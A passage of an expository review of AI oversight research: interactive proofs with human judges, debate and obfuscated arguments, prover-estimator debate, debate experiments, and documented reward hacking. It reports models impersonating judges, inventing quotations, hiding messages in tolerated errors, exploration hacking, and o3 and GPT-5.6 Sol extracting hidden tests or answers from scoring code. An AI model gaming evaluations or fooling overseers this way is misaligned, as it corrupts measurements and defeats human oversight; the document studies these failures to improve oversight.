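Chen and colleagues avoid the obstacle by considering only ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's replies are wrong. For these, their most efficient protocol needs one prover and on the order of 1/ε questions.

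The prover first runs the whole computation and lists every question with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it cannot change any entry later. It then uses an existing method for problems in NP to prove that it knows a list with this fingerprint whose answers lead to the claimed output. This step requires no human judgment. A false output can now come only from false answers on the list, and because the computation is robust, there must be many of them. The verifier therefore picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks the person the same questions.

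With a million judgments and ε = 1%, a false output requires more than 10,000 false answers. The verifier checks 2/ε entries, or 200, and misses every false answer with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. Checking 1,000 entries would reduce this to about 1 in 23,000. These probabilities don't depend on the total number of judgments, so checking 200 entries would work equally well for a billion judgments.

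The saving is large, but the protocol can easily reject an honest prover, because the verifier rejects if even one checked answer differs from the person's reply. An AI system would presumably have to predict most of the person's answers, and one that predicted 99 percent of them correctly would pass 200 checks only about 13 percent of the time. An honest prover could also be rejected because the person answered the same question differently on different days. A practical version would have to tolerate some mismatches and check more entries to compensate.

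Chen and colleagues also describe a protocol that needs only one question and no robustness, but its oracle must answer at points like (10, 7). Someone with a complete database can calculate such answers, but a person relying on judgment has no equivalent way to produce them.

### One fatal detail

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgment, because people make errors and an output that changes with a handful of their answers isn't very meaningful. When a computation isn't robust, they suggest adding redundancy, such as by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

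Their opening example, taken from earlier work on debate, fits this defence poorly. It is a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, because one bad clause can ruin it. A single detail can likewise make an outcome catastrophic.

Suppose people approve an outcome only if none of a million judgments about its details is "catastrophic". If 5 percent of the details are catastrophic, a lying prover has to misreport 50,000 of them, and 200 random checks will expose a lie with probability above 99.99 percent. If only one detail is catastrophic, the prover needs only one lie, which 200 checks will find about once in 5,000 attempts. Random checks therefore reliably catch lies about widespread harm, such as a universe full of molecule-sized smiley faces, but usually miss a lie about harm in one place, such as a toxin in an otherwise good burrito.

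If people approved any outcome with fewer than 5 percent bad details, the computation would be robust and a verifier could check quickly whether an outcome passed. But under this more lenient rule, people would also approve an outcome with one fatal detail.

Majority voting helps less than it seems to. Suppose 101 people judge each of the million details, giving 101 million answers. The method has to withstand false answers wherever they fall, and a liar can still hide the one fatal detail by misreporting 51 answers, or about one in two million. Guarding against this with random checks would take about four million questions, compared with one million to ask one person about every detail.

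Voting also relies on people erring independently. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda, describes the biases of human judges as highly correlated, both over time and from one judge to another. If everyone overlooks the same danger, 101 votes are little more reliable than one. AISI also expects most practical computations to contain at least one unstable point, such as an early step that breaks a problem into parts, where one mistake could ruin everything after it. The list of a million questions is such a point, because checking the answers won't help if the list omits the question that mattered. AISI lists as an open problem whether some form of error correction could make arguments in ordinary language stable.

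Debate handles a single fatal detail well if the opponent can and will point to it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a third option, which needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. Whoever answers a question digitally signs the answer, and the prover then shows that it has signed answers leading to the claimed output. The prover can't forge a signed answer of "harmless" for the fatal detail. But somebody has to give and sign all million answers, so the method saves time for the verifier but not for the person answering, and everyone has to trust the signer.

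### Restoring the prover to an earlier state

The protocol with 200 checks relies on cryptography. A prover that could break the fingerprint could change its list after learning which entries the verifier had picked, and a superhuman system might be able to do this. Guan and colleagues mention recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that if correct would refute a standard assumption about the difficulty of satisfiability. Chen and colleagues have versions without cryptography, but these require more work from the verifier and more questions when later judgments depend on earlier ones.

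Guan and colleagues replace the cryptography with rewinding. A verifier that controls the computer running an AI model can save the model's state and restore it later. The prover works out its complete list of answers but doesn't send it. The verifier asks for one entry, restores the saved state, asks for another, and so on. The prover has no memory of the earlier questions, so it can't adapt its answers to them and can do no better than a prover that wrote its list down in advance.

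Christiano and Beth Barnes had proposed a related idea for debate in 2020, called cross-examination. One debater asks the other a series of questions, and the other answers each one without seeing its earlier answers. With perfect play, this extends debate to problems whose witnesses are exponentially long.

For robust computations, a rewindable proof still needs on the order of 1/ε questions, and a cheating prover succeeds at most one time in three, however much computing power it has. Repeating the proof lowers that figure. The verifier also has to read the full description of the computation once, before the first use. The guarantee is weaker than that of an ordinary interactive proof because it covers only provers that the verifier can fully rewind. A cheating prover that can write to storage outside the saved state could record earlier questions there, and the proof would no longer be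 sound. The method therefore suits a model on an isolated machine much better than one with access to files or a network.

Guan and colleagues measured how many questions and how much time their protocol needs, using a small image classifier as the oracle. The classifier receives six bright pixels of a handwritten digit and predicts whether the digit is, for example, a 7. The computation collects up to 67 million such predictions on random sets of pixels and takes the majority. The verifier needed about 76 questions regardless of the number of predictions, and its chance of accepting a false result was at most about one in a trillion. With 67 million predictions, the verifier took 12 percent as long as the whole computation would have, but the prover took about 60 times as long as the computation.

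A majority vote is unusually easy to check. Seventy-six random checks give such confidence only if roughly three in ten of the answers would have to be wrong to change the result. In a search for one fatal detail, a single wrong answer could change it.

### When the judge is wrong

All these proofs treat the person's reply as correct by definition. They can show that the prover has reported what the person would say, but not that the person is right. Lechner and colleagues study what happens when debaters learn from a judge who sometimes errs.

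In one model of debate, two debaters face a long series of cases. For each case, they propose a yes-or-no answer, exchange arguments and receive the judge's verdict. They know which standards the judge might be applying, but not which one the judge actually uses, and nobody tells them the true answer. They make a mistake whenever their proposed answer differs from the true one.

The debate learning dimension, d, measures how hard the judge's standard is to learn. It is the smallest limit on mistakes that two cooperating debaters can guarantee if they don't use randomness and the judge never errs. If d is 20, the best pair never makes more than 20 mistakes, but any such pair will make at least 20 on some series of cases.

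Suppose the judge gives wrong verdicts in k rounds. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d there is a set of possible standards for which every learner makes at least on the order of d·k mistakes. They also describe a method that makes at most 16·d·k mistakes on average for any set of standards with dimension d, so the two bounds match up to a constant factor. This is about how many mistakes the debaters would make if each wrong verdict forced them to relearn the standard from the beginning.

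Judging errors do much less harm to learners that see labels directly. In ordinary online learning, the number of mistakes is at most about k + √(k·L) + L, where L is a measure of difficulty similar to d. Suppose there are a million rounds, the judge errs in 1 percent of them, and the difficulty is 20 in both settings. Ignoring constant factors, the ordinary learner makes at most about 10,500 mistakes, slightly more than the judge's 10,000, while the debaters may make 200,000, or one in every five rounds. Further training doesn't lower this rate, because the judge keeps giving wrong verdicts.

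The difference arises because a debate's verdict depends on the arguments as well as the answer. When the judge rules against the debaters, they can't tell whether their answer was false, they argued badly for a true one, or the judge made an error. The theorem describes a worst case, and real judges' standards may be easier to learn from than those in the proof. But the debaters in the theorem cooperate to find the truth, so the loss occurs even when neither tries to deceive the judge.

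## Arguments whose flaw neither side can locate

The guarantees for debate assume perfect play. Real debaters have limited time and ability, so debate helps a judge only if refuting a lie is usually easier than telling one. In 2020, two supporters of the method found a reason to doubt that refuting is easier, based on debates between people.

### Debates about physics problems

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates in which one person defended the right answer to a physics question and another defended a wrong one. The questions involved things like icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The researchers first hired judges through an online platform, but many judged carelessly. They then accepted only people who got all five questions right on a critical-reasoning test and at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges read carefully but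 would have struggled to solve the problems themselves.

Dishonest debaters had many tactics, such as avoiding precise answers, using ambiguous words and later claiming whichever meaning suited them, or combining true statements into a misleading whole. The researchers responded by requiring debaters to state explicit claims. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, until the judge could decide a claim directly. To catch shifting meanings, a debater's teammate who had seen the debate only up to an ambiguous statement had to answer questions about it.

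These rules did not stop what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion whose faulty step neither debater can locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, perhaps because they solved the problem another way, but knowing this doesn't help them find the error.

A dishonest debater can build such an argument with simple logic. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A be a statement that is as likely to be true as false. The debater claims "A" and "A implies F". Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody who is unsure about A can say which. The debater then supports each claim with two more, built in a similar way around another uncertain statement. Exactly one of these four claims is false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

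The honest debater can only reply that each claim has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two cases apart. Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. Two of them had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident about a single step to side with the honest debater.

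Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. This is suggestive evidence, but they present worked examples and don't report how often judges were fooled. Someone replying below the post acknowledged that nobody had systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws.

### A composite number presented as prime

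Suppose N is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. Both debaters know from a quick test that N is composite, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime. To support this, it divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into 1,000 equal intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of N. Only the smaller of the two primes lies in this range, so exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false.

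Assume the judge can check only whether a particular number divides N. The judge can't follow the theorem behind the quick test, so the honest debater has to produce a factor to win. It doesn't know which interval to challenge, and a random challenge has a 0.1 percent chance of hitting the false claim. Even a correct guess leaves an interval of about 10²⁹⁷ numbers, which the dishonest debater can split into 1,000 smaller intervals, forcing another guess. The chance of three correct guesses in a row is one in a billion. In almost every debate, the judge ends up checking a number that does not divide N and concludes that the challenge was mistaken.

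The dishonest debater didn't need to know the factors either. It wrote its argument in moments, but refuting it requires a computation that nobody knows how to do.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to defeat debate in practice. A more capable judge could learn that the proof behind the quick test is easy to inspect and that factoring is hard, so the failure to find a factor means little. They worry about arguments without such a visible difference. An expert may distrust an approach because similar ones have become messy, but struggle to justify that feeling step by step to a layperson.

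The same thing could happen in a debate about whether an objective permits a catastrophe. An opponent might have good general reasons to think the objective unsafe, just as the quick test shows that N is composite, but still be unable to describe a catastrophic outcome. The opponent's failure to name one would then be poor evidence of safety, even if the opponent were honest and trying hard.

One commenter suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments at the start. This works when the arguments are short enough, but it gives up the main advantage of debate, which was settling long arguments by examining only a small part of them. Barnes and Christiano describe the loss in terms of complexity classes. If the debaters can do only polynomial-time work, debate can be trusted for problems in MA, where a prover sends one written proof and the verifier checks it with the help of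 random choices. MA is probably much smaller than PSPACE, the class debate covers with perfect play. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an AI's own reasoning can be short while the version a person could judge is too long for the AI to write out.

### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose giving the opponent an easier job. A prover still builds the argument, but its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

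1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states how likely each answer is. The prover gets a small reward that is larger, on average, the more probability the estimator gave to its answer.
2. The prover splits the question into a few subclaims that together settle it. It also says whether the estimator's last probability was too low, too high or about right.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
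4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the question that the prover split. If it differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains and the estimator loses in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover pays.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the question for the next round.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and that verdict takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

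In the example with N, the estimator can assign 100 percent probability to N being composite, 99.9 percent to each interval claim being true, and 100 percent to exactly one of those claims being false. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 4. The prover then chooses an interval, and we can suppose that later rounds reveal whether the factor is there. If the prover bets that 99.9 percent was too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, which averages to zero. The opposite bet also averages zero. The prover could gain on average only if it had information about where the factor was, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from everyone, including itself.

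The new rules make things harder for honest provers. Suppose N is prime, so all 1,000 interval claims are true. A dishonest estimator can again say that exactly one is false and give each a 99.9 percent probability of being true. This wrongly implies that N is composite, but the probability for any single interval is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so the prover can win very little by challenging it.

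The protocol excludes such cases by requiring honest provers to have a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. If 400 of 600 studies are favourable, critics would have to overturn about 100 of the 400, or a quarter, to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 1,000 subclaims to be true, ρ is 1,000. Arguments that one wrong detail can ruin are therefore unstable, and they were also the difficult case for random spot-checks.

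The main theorem has two parts, where d is the number of times the debate splits a question. First, an honest prover that has the correct answers to all the subclaims and a ρ-stable argument has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is. Second, for any prover, there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the prover's average payoff below its share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the honest prover's expected payoff is at least 1/4,096. The estimator in the second part limits a prover that answers correctly 60 percent of the time to 60 percent of that, plus η.

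The limit on dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it along with the false ones, which is inconvenient but safe. The guarantee also applies to averages over many questions, so it shows that training should reward truthful provers but doesn't let a judge tell from one debate who was right. A revision dated July 2026 corrects an error in the original version's definition of stability and main theorem.

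Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but their bound allows much more. If each split produces q subclaims and the question has length n, the estimator may need on the order of q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² steps, each of which can consult the prover. Splitting N's range into 1,000 intervals at once would make 2^(3q) impractically large, so a practical debate would have to halve the range about ten times. The error η must also be small compared with the honest prover's payoff. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, guaranteeing correct answers 95 percent of the time makes 1/η² about 170 billion. The step count is an upper limit, and a trained model might need far fewer steps.

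A more serious gap is that the theorem shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof builds one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in the cases where debate is needed. Training would have to find one some other way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested the protocol with language models on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

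### Assumptions left to defend

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a safety case would need if developers trained a somewhat superhuman research agent through debate. In their scenario, the agent works inside an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. Debate training continues while the agent is in use.

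The developers would have to show that:

- training has led the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible;
- playing the game well means answering correctly almost all the time;
- the error rate stays low during use;
- the remaining errors can't add up to serious harm.

The first claim fails if the agent deliberately avoids certain arguments during training, so that training never rewards them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. For instance, a debater might never mention a certain kind of flaw, to keep people unaware of it. Buhl and colleagues say nobody currently knows how to rule this out, and they call it a major gap.

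The second claim relies on prover-estimator debate or something like it to deal with obfuscated arguments, and on the relevant questions having stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for stability blank. They also point out that a prover could use a word in different senses in different subclaims. A person who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice. Cross-examination can expose such a shift, but prover-estimator debate has no equivalent.

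The second claim also assumes good human input, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be among the hardest assumptions to defend. They think random mistakes by judges will average out over training, but not mistakes that most people make in the same way. In practice, an AI model would imitate human judges for most questions, so developers would also have to show that it imitates them faithfully.

Making each question small doesn't guarantee reliable answers. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

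Zhang and colleagues analyse a review that rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. Each added check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but gives the reviewer another chance to reject a true one by mistake. If an argument has one false step in 1,000, a reviewer needs about 3,000 random checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding an error. If the reviewer also wrongly fails one sound step in 1,000, a correct argument has only a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 checks. A reviewer whose error rate is as low as the argument's still can't separate good arguments from bad ones this way.

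The sketch is also limited to settings where a few bad actions can't do much damage, and to questions that don't involve value judgements. Deciding whether an objective is safe to pursue without further review meets neither condition, since one outcome may be irreversible and calling it a catastrophe is a value judgement. Buhl and colleagues don't think even this limited argument is strong with current techniques.

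### Experiments with human and model judges

Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge questions the adviser. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue about short stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the correct answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, and 60 percent of the time when they had neither the story nor any arguments. For model judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent.

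These judges could learn a lot from the debaters just because the debaters had read the story. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind also tested tasks where the judge had the same material as the debaters, with more mixed results. As Zhang and colleagues note, judges in both studies did worse with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. So an opponent protects judges against a misleading consultant, but it is less clear from this early work whether an opponent also helps them with a problem that is too hard for them.

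The models in these two studies were not trained to win debates. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to show that such training can make judges more accurate. They also used questions about long texts. Later experiments used problems in code, logic and mathematics, where the judge has all the information but may not be able to work out the answer.

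In 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above some level of ability. They tested pairs of stronger and weaker models from the same families, such as Claude Opus 4.6 as debater and Opus 4.5 as judge. They scored correct and incorrect verdicts separately because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree with whoever proposed the answer, which a plain accuracy figure can hide.

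In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by drawing several answers from a model and keeping the one that did best in the debate. Choosing from ten answers raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percent, though in some cases selection also began to favour answers that fooled the judge. More rounds of debate reduced this effect. Improving the critic as well as the proposer made no clear difference, which is surprising if debate works because each side forces the other to get better.

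The most informative result so far comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems by itself. In one version, the judge read only the solution, and its verdict served as the reward. In the debate version, it also read a short critique by a second copy of the model, which received a higher reward when the solution received a lower one. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

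| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key replaces the judge | 77.3% |

The difference in peak accuracy is small, but what happens later in training matters more. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell. The model had learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90 percent of its solutions contained such text when training was 30 percent complete. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at recognizing wrong answers for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak. This is an advantage when developers have no answer key, because they could not tell when to stop training.

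In early trials without a word limit, however, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long text by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to between 50 and 150 words. They also told it to confirm correct solutions, but this made no lasting difference because the reward favoured attacking them. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again, though the solver's replies relied on capital letters and accusations.

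In a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable as long as the solver learns to give correct answers. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues for a client regardless of guilt. This is reasonable for training, because only the solver's first answer matters afterwards. But they concede that the word limit may keep out substantive criticism, and that already misaligned debaters could easily collude.

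Another trial bears directly on whether truth has an advantage. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the correct answers available. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too erratic. Unlike in an obfuscated argument, where the flaw is hidden from the critic, the critic here could often recognize a wrong solution but still had trouble convincing the judge that it was wrong.

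A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, also raised the solver's accuracy, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. The problems in that experiment were easier, and the model could solve most of them from the start. Both teams used mathematics problems and model judges, so the results may not carry over to human judges or to questions without a definite answer, where a persuasive falsehood may be harder to tell from a good argument.

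### True statements and persuasive ones

Even a debate that ends in the right verdict can mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with many different sets of accurate statements. It can choose which statements to present, how to frame them and how to order them so that they serve a hidden aim.

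Holland and colleagues study a form of debate in which one side repeatedly reports probabilities and the other may challenge any report that is too inaccurate. The rules have to allow small errors, and a debater can use these to send a message. Suppose the true probability is always 50 percent and the rules tolerate an error of one percentage point. A debater can report 51 percent throughout to hint at one thing, or 49 percent to hint at another. If the debate draws its next steps using the reported probabilities, 10,000 rounds will produce about 5,100 positive results in the first case and 4,900 in the second, which are easy to tell apart. Every report is within the allowed error, and the verdict can still be correct. Holland and colleagues prove that the information revealed this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and they suggest checking for errors that persist in one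 direction over many rounds.

They measure how much the transcript reveals, not how far it changes a judge's mind. But the freedom they describe also exists when a system shows people outcomes for approval. If people would approve any of a hundred outcomes, the system can show them the one that suits its own purposes and describe it truthfully while emphasizing its advantages.

Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading someone to donate is different from convincing them of a falsehood, so this doesn't show that judges of a debate would choose the wrong side. Both sides in a debate have the same persuasive skill, and the result depends on whether that skill is more useful to the side that is right. When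 a person hears only one system's account of the outcome it proposes, there is no opponent to offset that skill.

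## Reward exploits that people were shown

For about ten years, researchers have collected cases of reward hacking, in which an AI system scores highly without doing what they wanted. Most of these systems used reinforcement learning, trying things out and gradually doing more of whatever earned a high reward. The cases are directly relevant to the proposal to show people outcomes, because people looked at what these systems did and either recognized the exploit or missed it.

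### A racing boat and a robot hand

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as its objective. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the system circled in an isolated lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20 percent more on average than human players. It could not have scored as much by completing the course normally, so the problem was the choice of objective, not how well the system had learned it.

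Anyone who knows what a race is can see the failure in a few seconds of video. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it. But somebody had to watch the boat to notice the failure, because a system that outscores people by 20 percent looks like an excellent racer in a table of results.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented a way to put people's judgment into the objective. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. The system works out a reward function that would explain these choices, trains on it, and shows the person more pairs where its predictions are uncertain. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour. A reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip.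 This is good evidence for the relative reading of the slogan, since people found it easier to judge a backflip than to specify one.

The method failed on another task, in which a simulated robot had to grasp objects. The objective was again the system's estimate of what its evaluators would prefer. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. The evaluators saw the scene from one angle and could not judge depth well enough to notice the gap. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

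Looking more carefully would probably not have helped these evaluators much, because the clip didn't show the gap. A second camera would have shown it at once. They could have recognized the failure if they had seen it, but that is a weaker ability than recognizing it in whatever the system displays. A more capable system might also interfere with the cameras and other sensors.

The two cases also differ in who supplied the reward. A program scored the boat, and the people watching it had no part in its training, so training did not favour exploits that would look good to them. The evaluators of the hand supplied its reward through their choices, so training could reinforce only the grasping failures that they mistook for success. Failures like the boat's may be easy to see largely because nobody had trained the system to satisfy a viewer, so they are weak evidence that people will recognize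 exploits in general.

### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a descendant of the 2017 method. They collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a reward model to imitate those judgments, then train the language model to earn high rewards from the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to catch.

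The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve benchmark problems, which had an average of 34 tests each. For the passage task, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Instead, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a couple of simple tests.

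Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. Each task used 250 sampled questions. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after the training.

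| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but the rate at which evaluators approved their outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first setting, evaluators' verdicts were wrong 58.5 percent of the time after the models were trained, which is worse than chance.

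The evaluators worked at least as hard after training as before. They used their full three minutes on the passages both times, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the model's outputs had changed. When arguing for a wrong answer before training, the model might contradict itself or invent irrelevant evidence, whereas afterwards it argued consistently and invented convincing statistics. Its wrong programs had usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed every test. The code was also more tangled, so evaluators relied more on tests and less on reading it. Wen and colleagues describe one program that passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's own. The earlier model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's tests, and its error was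 easy to find.

An automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity did no better. It had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but on these models it was little better than guessing.

The time limit explains part of the result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The study is therefore better evidence about hurried checking than about the best checking people can do.

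A more damaging criticism is that the training could only teach the language model to sound right. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that in about 86 to 88 percent of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage, so its scores could not be based on whether the answer matched the passage.

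Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern in the setting with general chat preferences, where rewards rose while accuracy slipped. They then switched to a newer model, gave both models the full passages and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. The reward hacking also disappeared when they changed the model but kept the shortened passages, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the human evaluations. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

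The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the information, because real evaluators often lack the time to read everything. But their paper did not mention this limit and presented the training as standard practice. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. Chandna and colleagues still consider the risk plausible, but think the reported effects are probably much inflated.

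The human results are harder to dismiss. Whatever the reason the models learned to mislead, people tried as hard as before and accepted many more wrong answers. The flawed setup may also resemble the supervision of a superhuman system more closely than the repaired one does. A reward model that never sees the passage lacks the facts needed to tell a true claim from a convincing false one. The researchers could supply the passage, but when people supervise a superhuman system, the system may be the only one with the missing facts.

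The repaired version does suggest that a model won't necessarily learn to mislead when it can find the right answer and the reward model can recognize it. Consistent with this, when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness in an additional run, the model became more accurate and its remaining errors misled people far less often. The 2026 mathematics experiment, in which a model learned to impersonate its judge, is more recent evidence of what training against a weak judge can do, though that judge was itself a model.

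### Cheating that changed a measurement

Unlike the boat's controller, which had no concept of a race, recent language models can describe what a task's designers wanted and still exploit the scoring. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated so much that METR could not reliably measure the model's ability.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.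 On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

- Counting them as failures, its usual rule, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
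- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data at all.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. The testers had recognized the cheating, but they still did not know whether the model could have done the tasks without it. METR relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

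METR could examine more than the final answers because OpenAI gave it access to the model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR had looked for cheating in earlier models, including OpenAI's o3. On some tasks, people inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. On tasks with a maximum score of 1, another language model read the records and flagged possible cheating. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people reviewed the flagged runs by hand. METR had improved the automatic monitors by the time of its progress report for February 2026.

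In one set of runs from a small 2025 comparison, the monitor found four cases of cheating and high scores revealed three, including two that the monitor had also found. If the two methods miss cases independently, a standard estimate of the total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, compared with the five they found together. The numbers are too small for a firm estimate, and independence is doubtful. A subtle exploit with an unremarkable score would probably escape both methods, and comparing them would not reveal it.

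Some of o3's exploits were easy to recognize because its output explained them. When METR asked it to write a fast program for a graphics chip, it wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned that answer, and disabled a step needed for accurate timing. A comment in the code described the trick. METR asked the model ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Without such an explanation, reviewers sometimes needed to know the task well and read the code closely to tell a clever shortcut from a cheat. In some runs, the model tried to read an answer file that did not exist, and METR was unsure whether to call that cheating.

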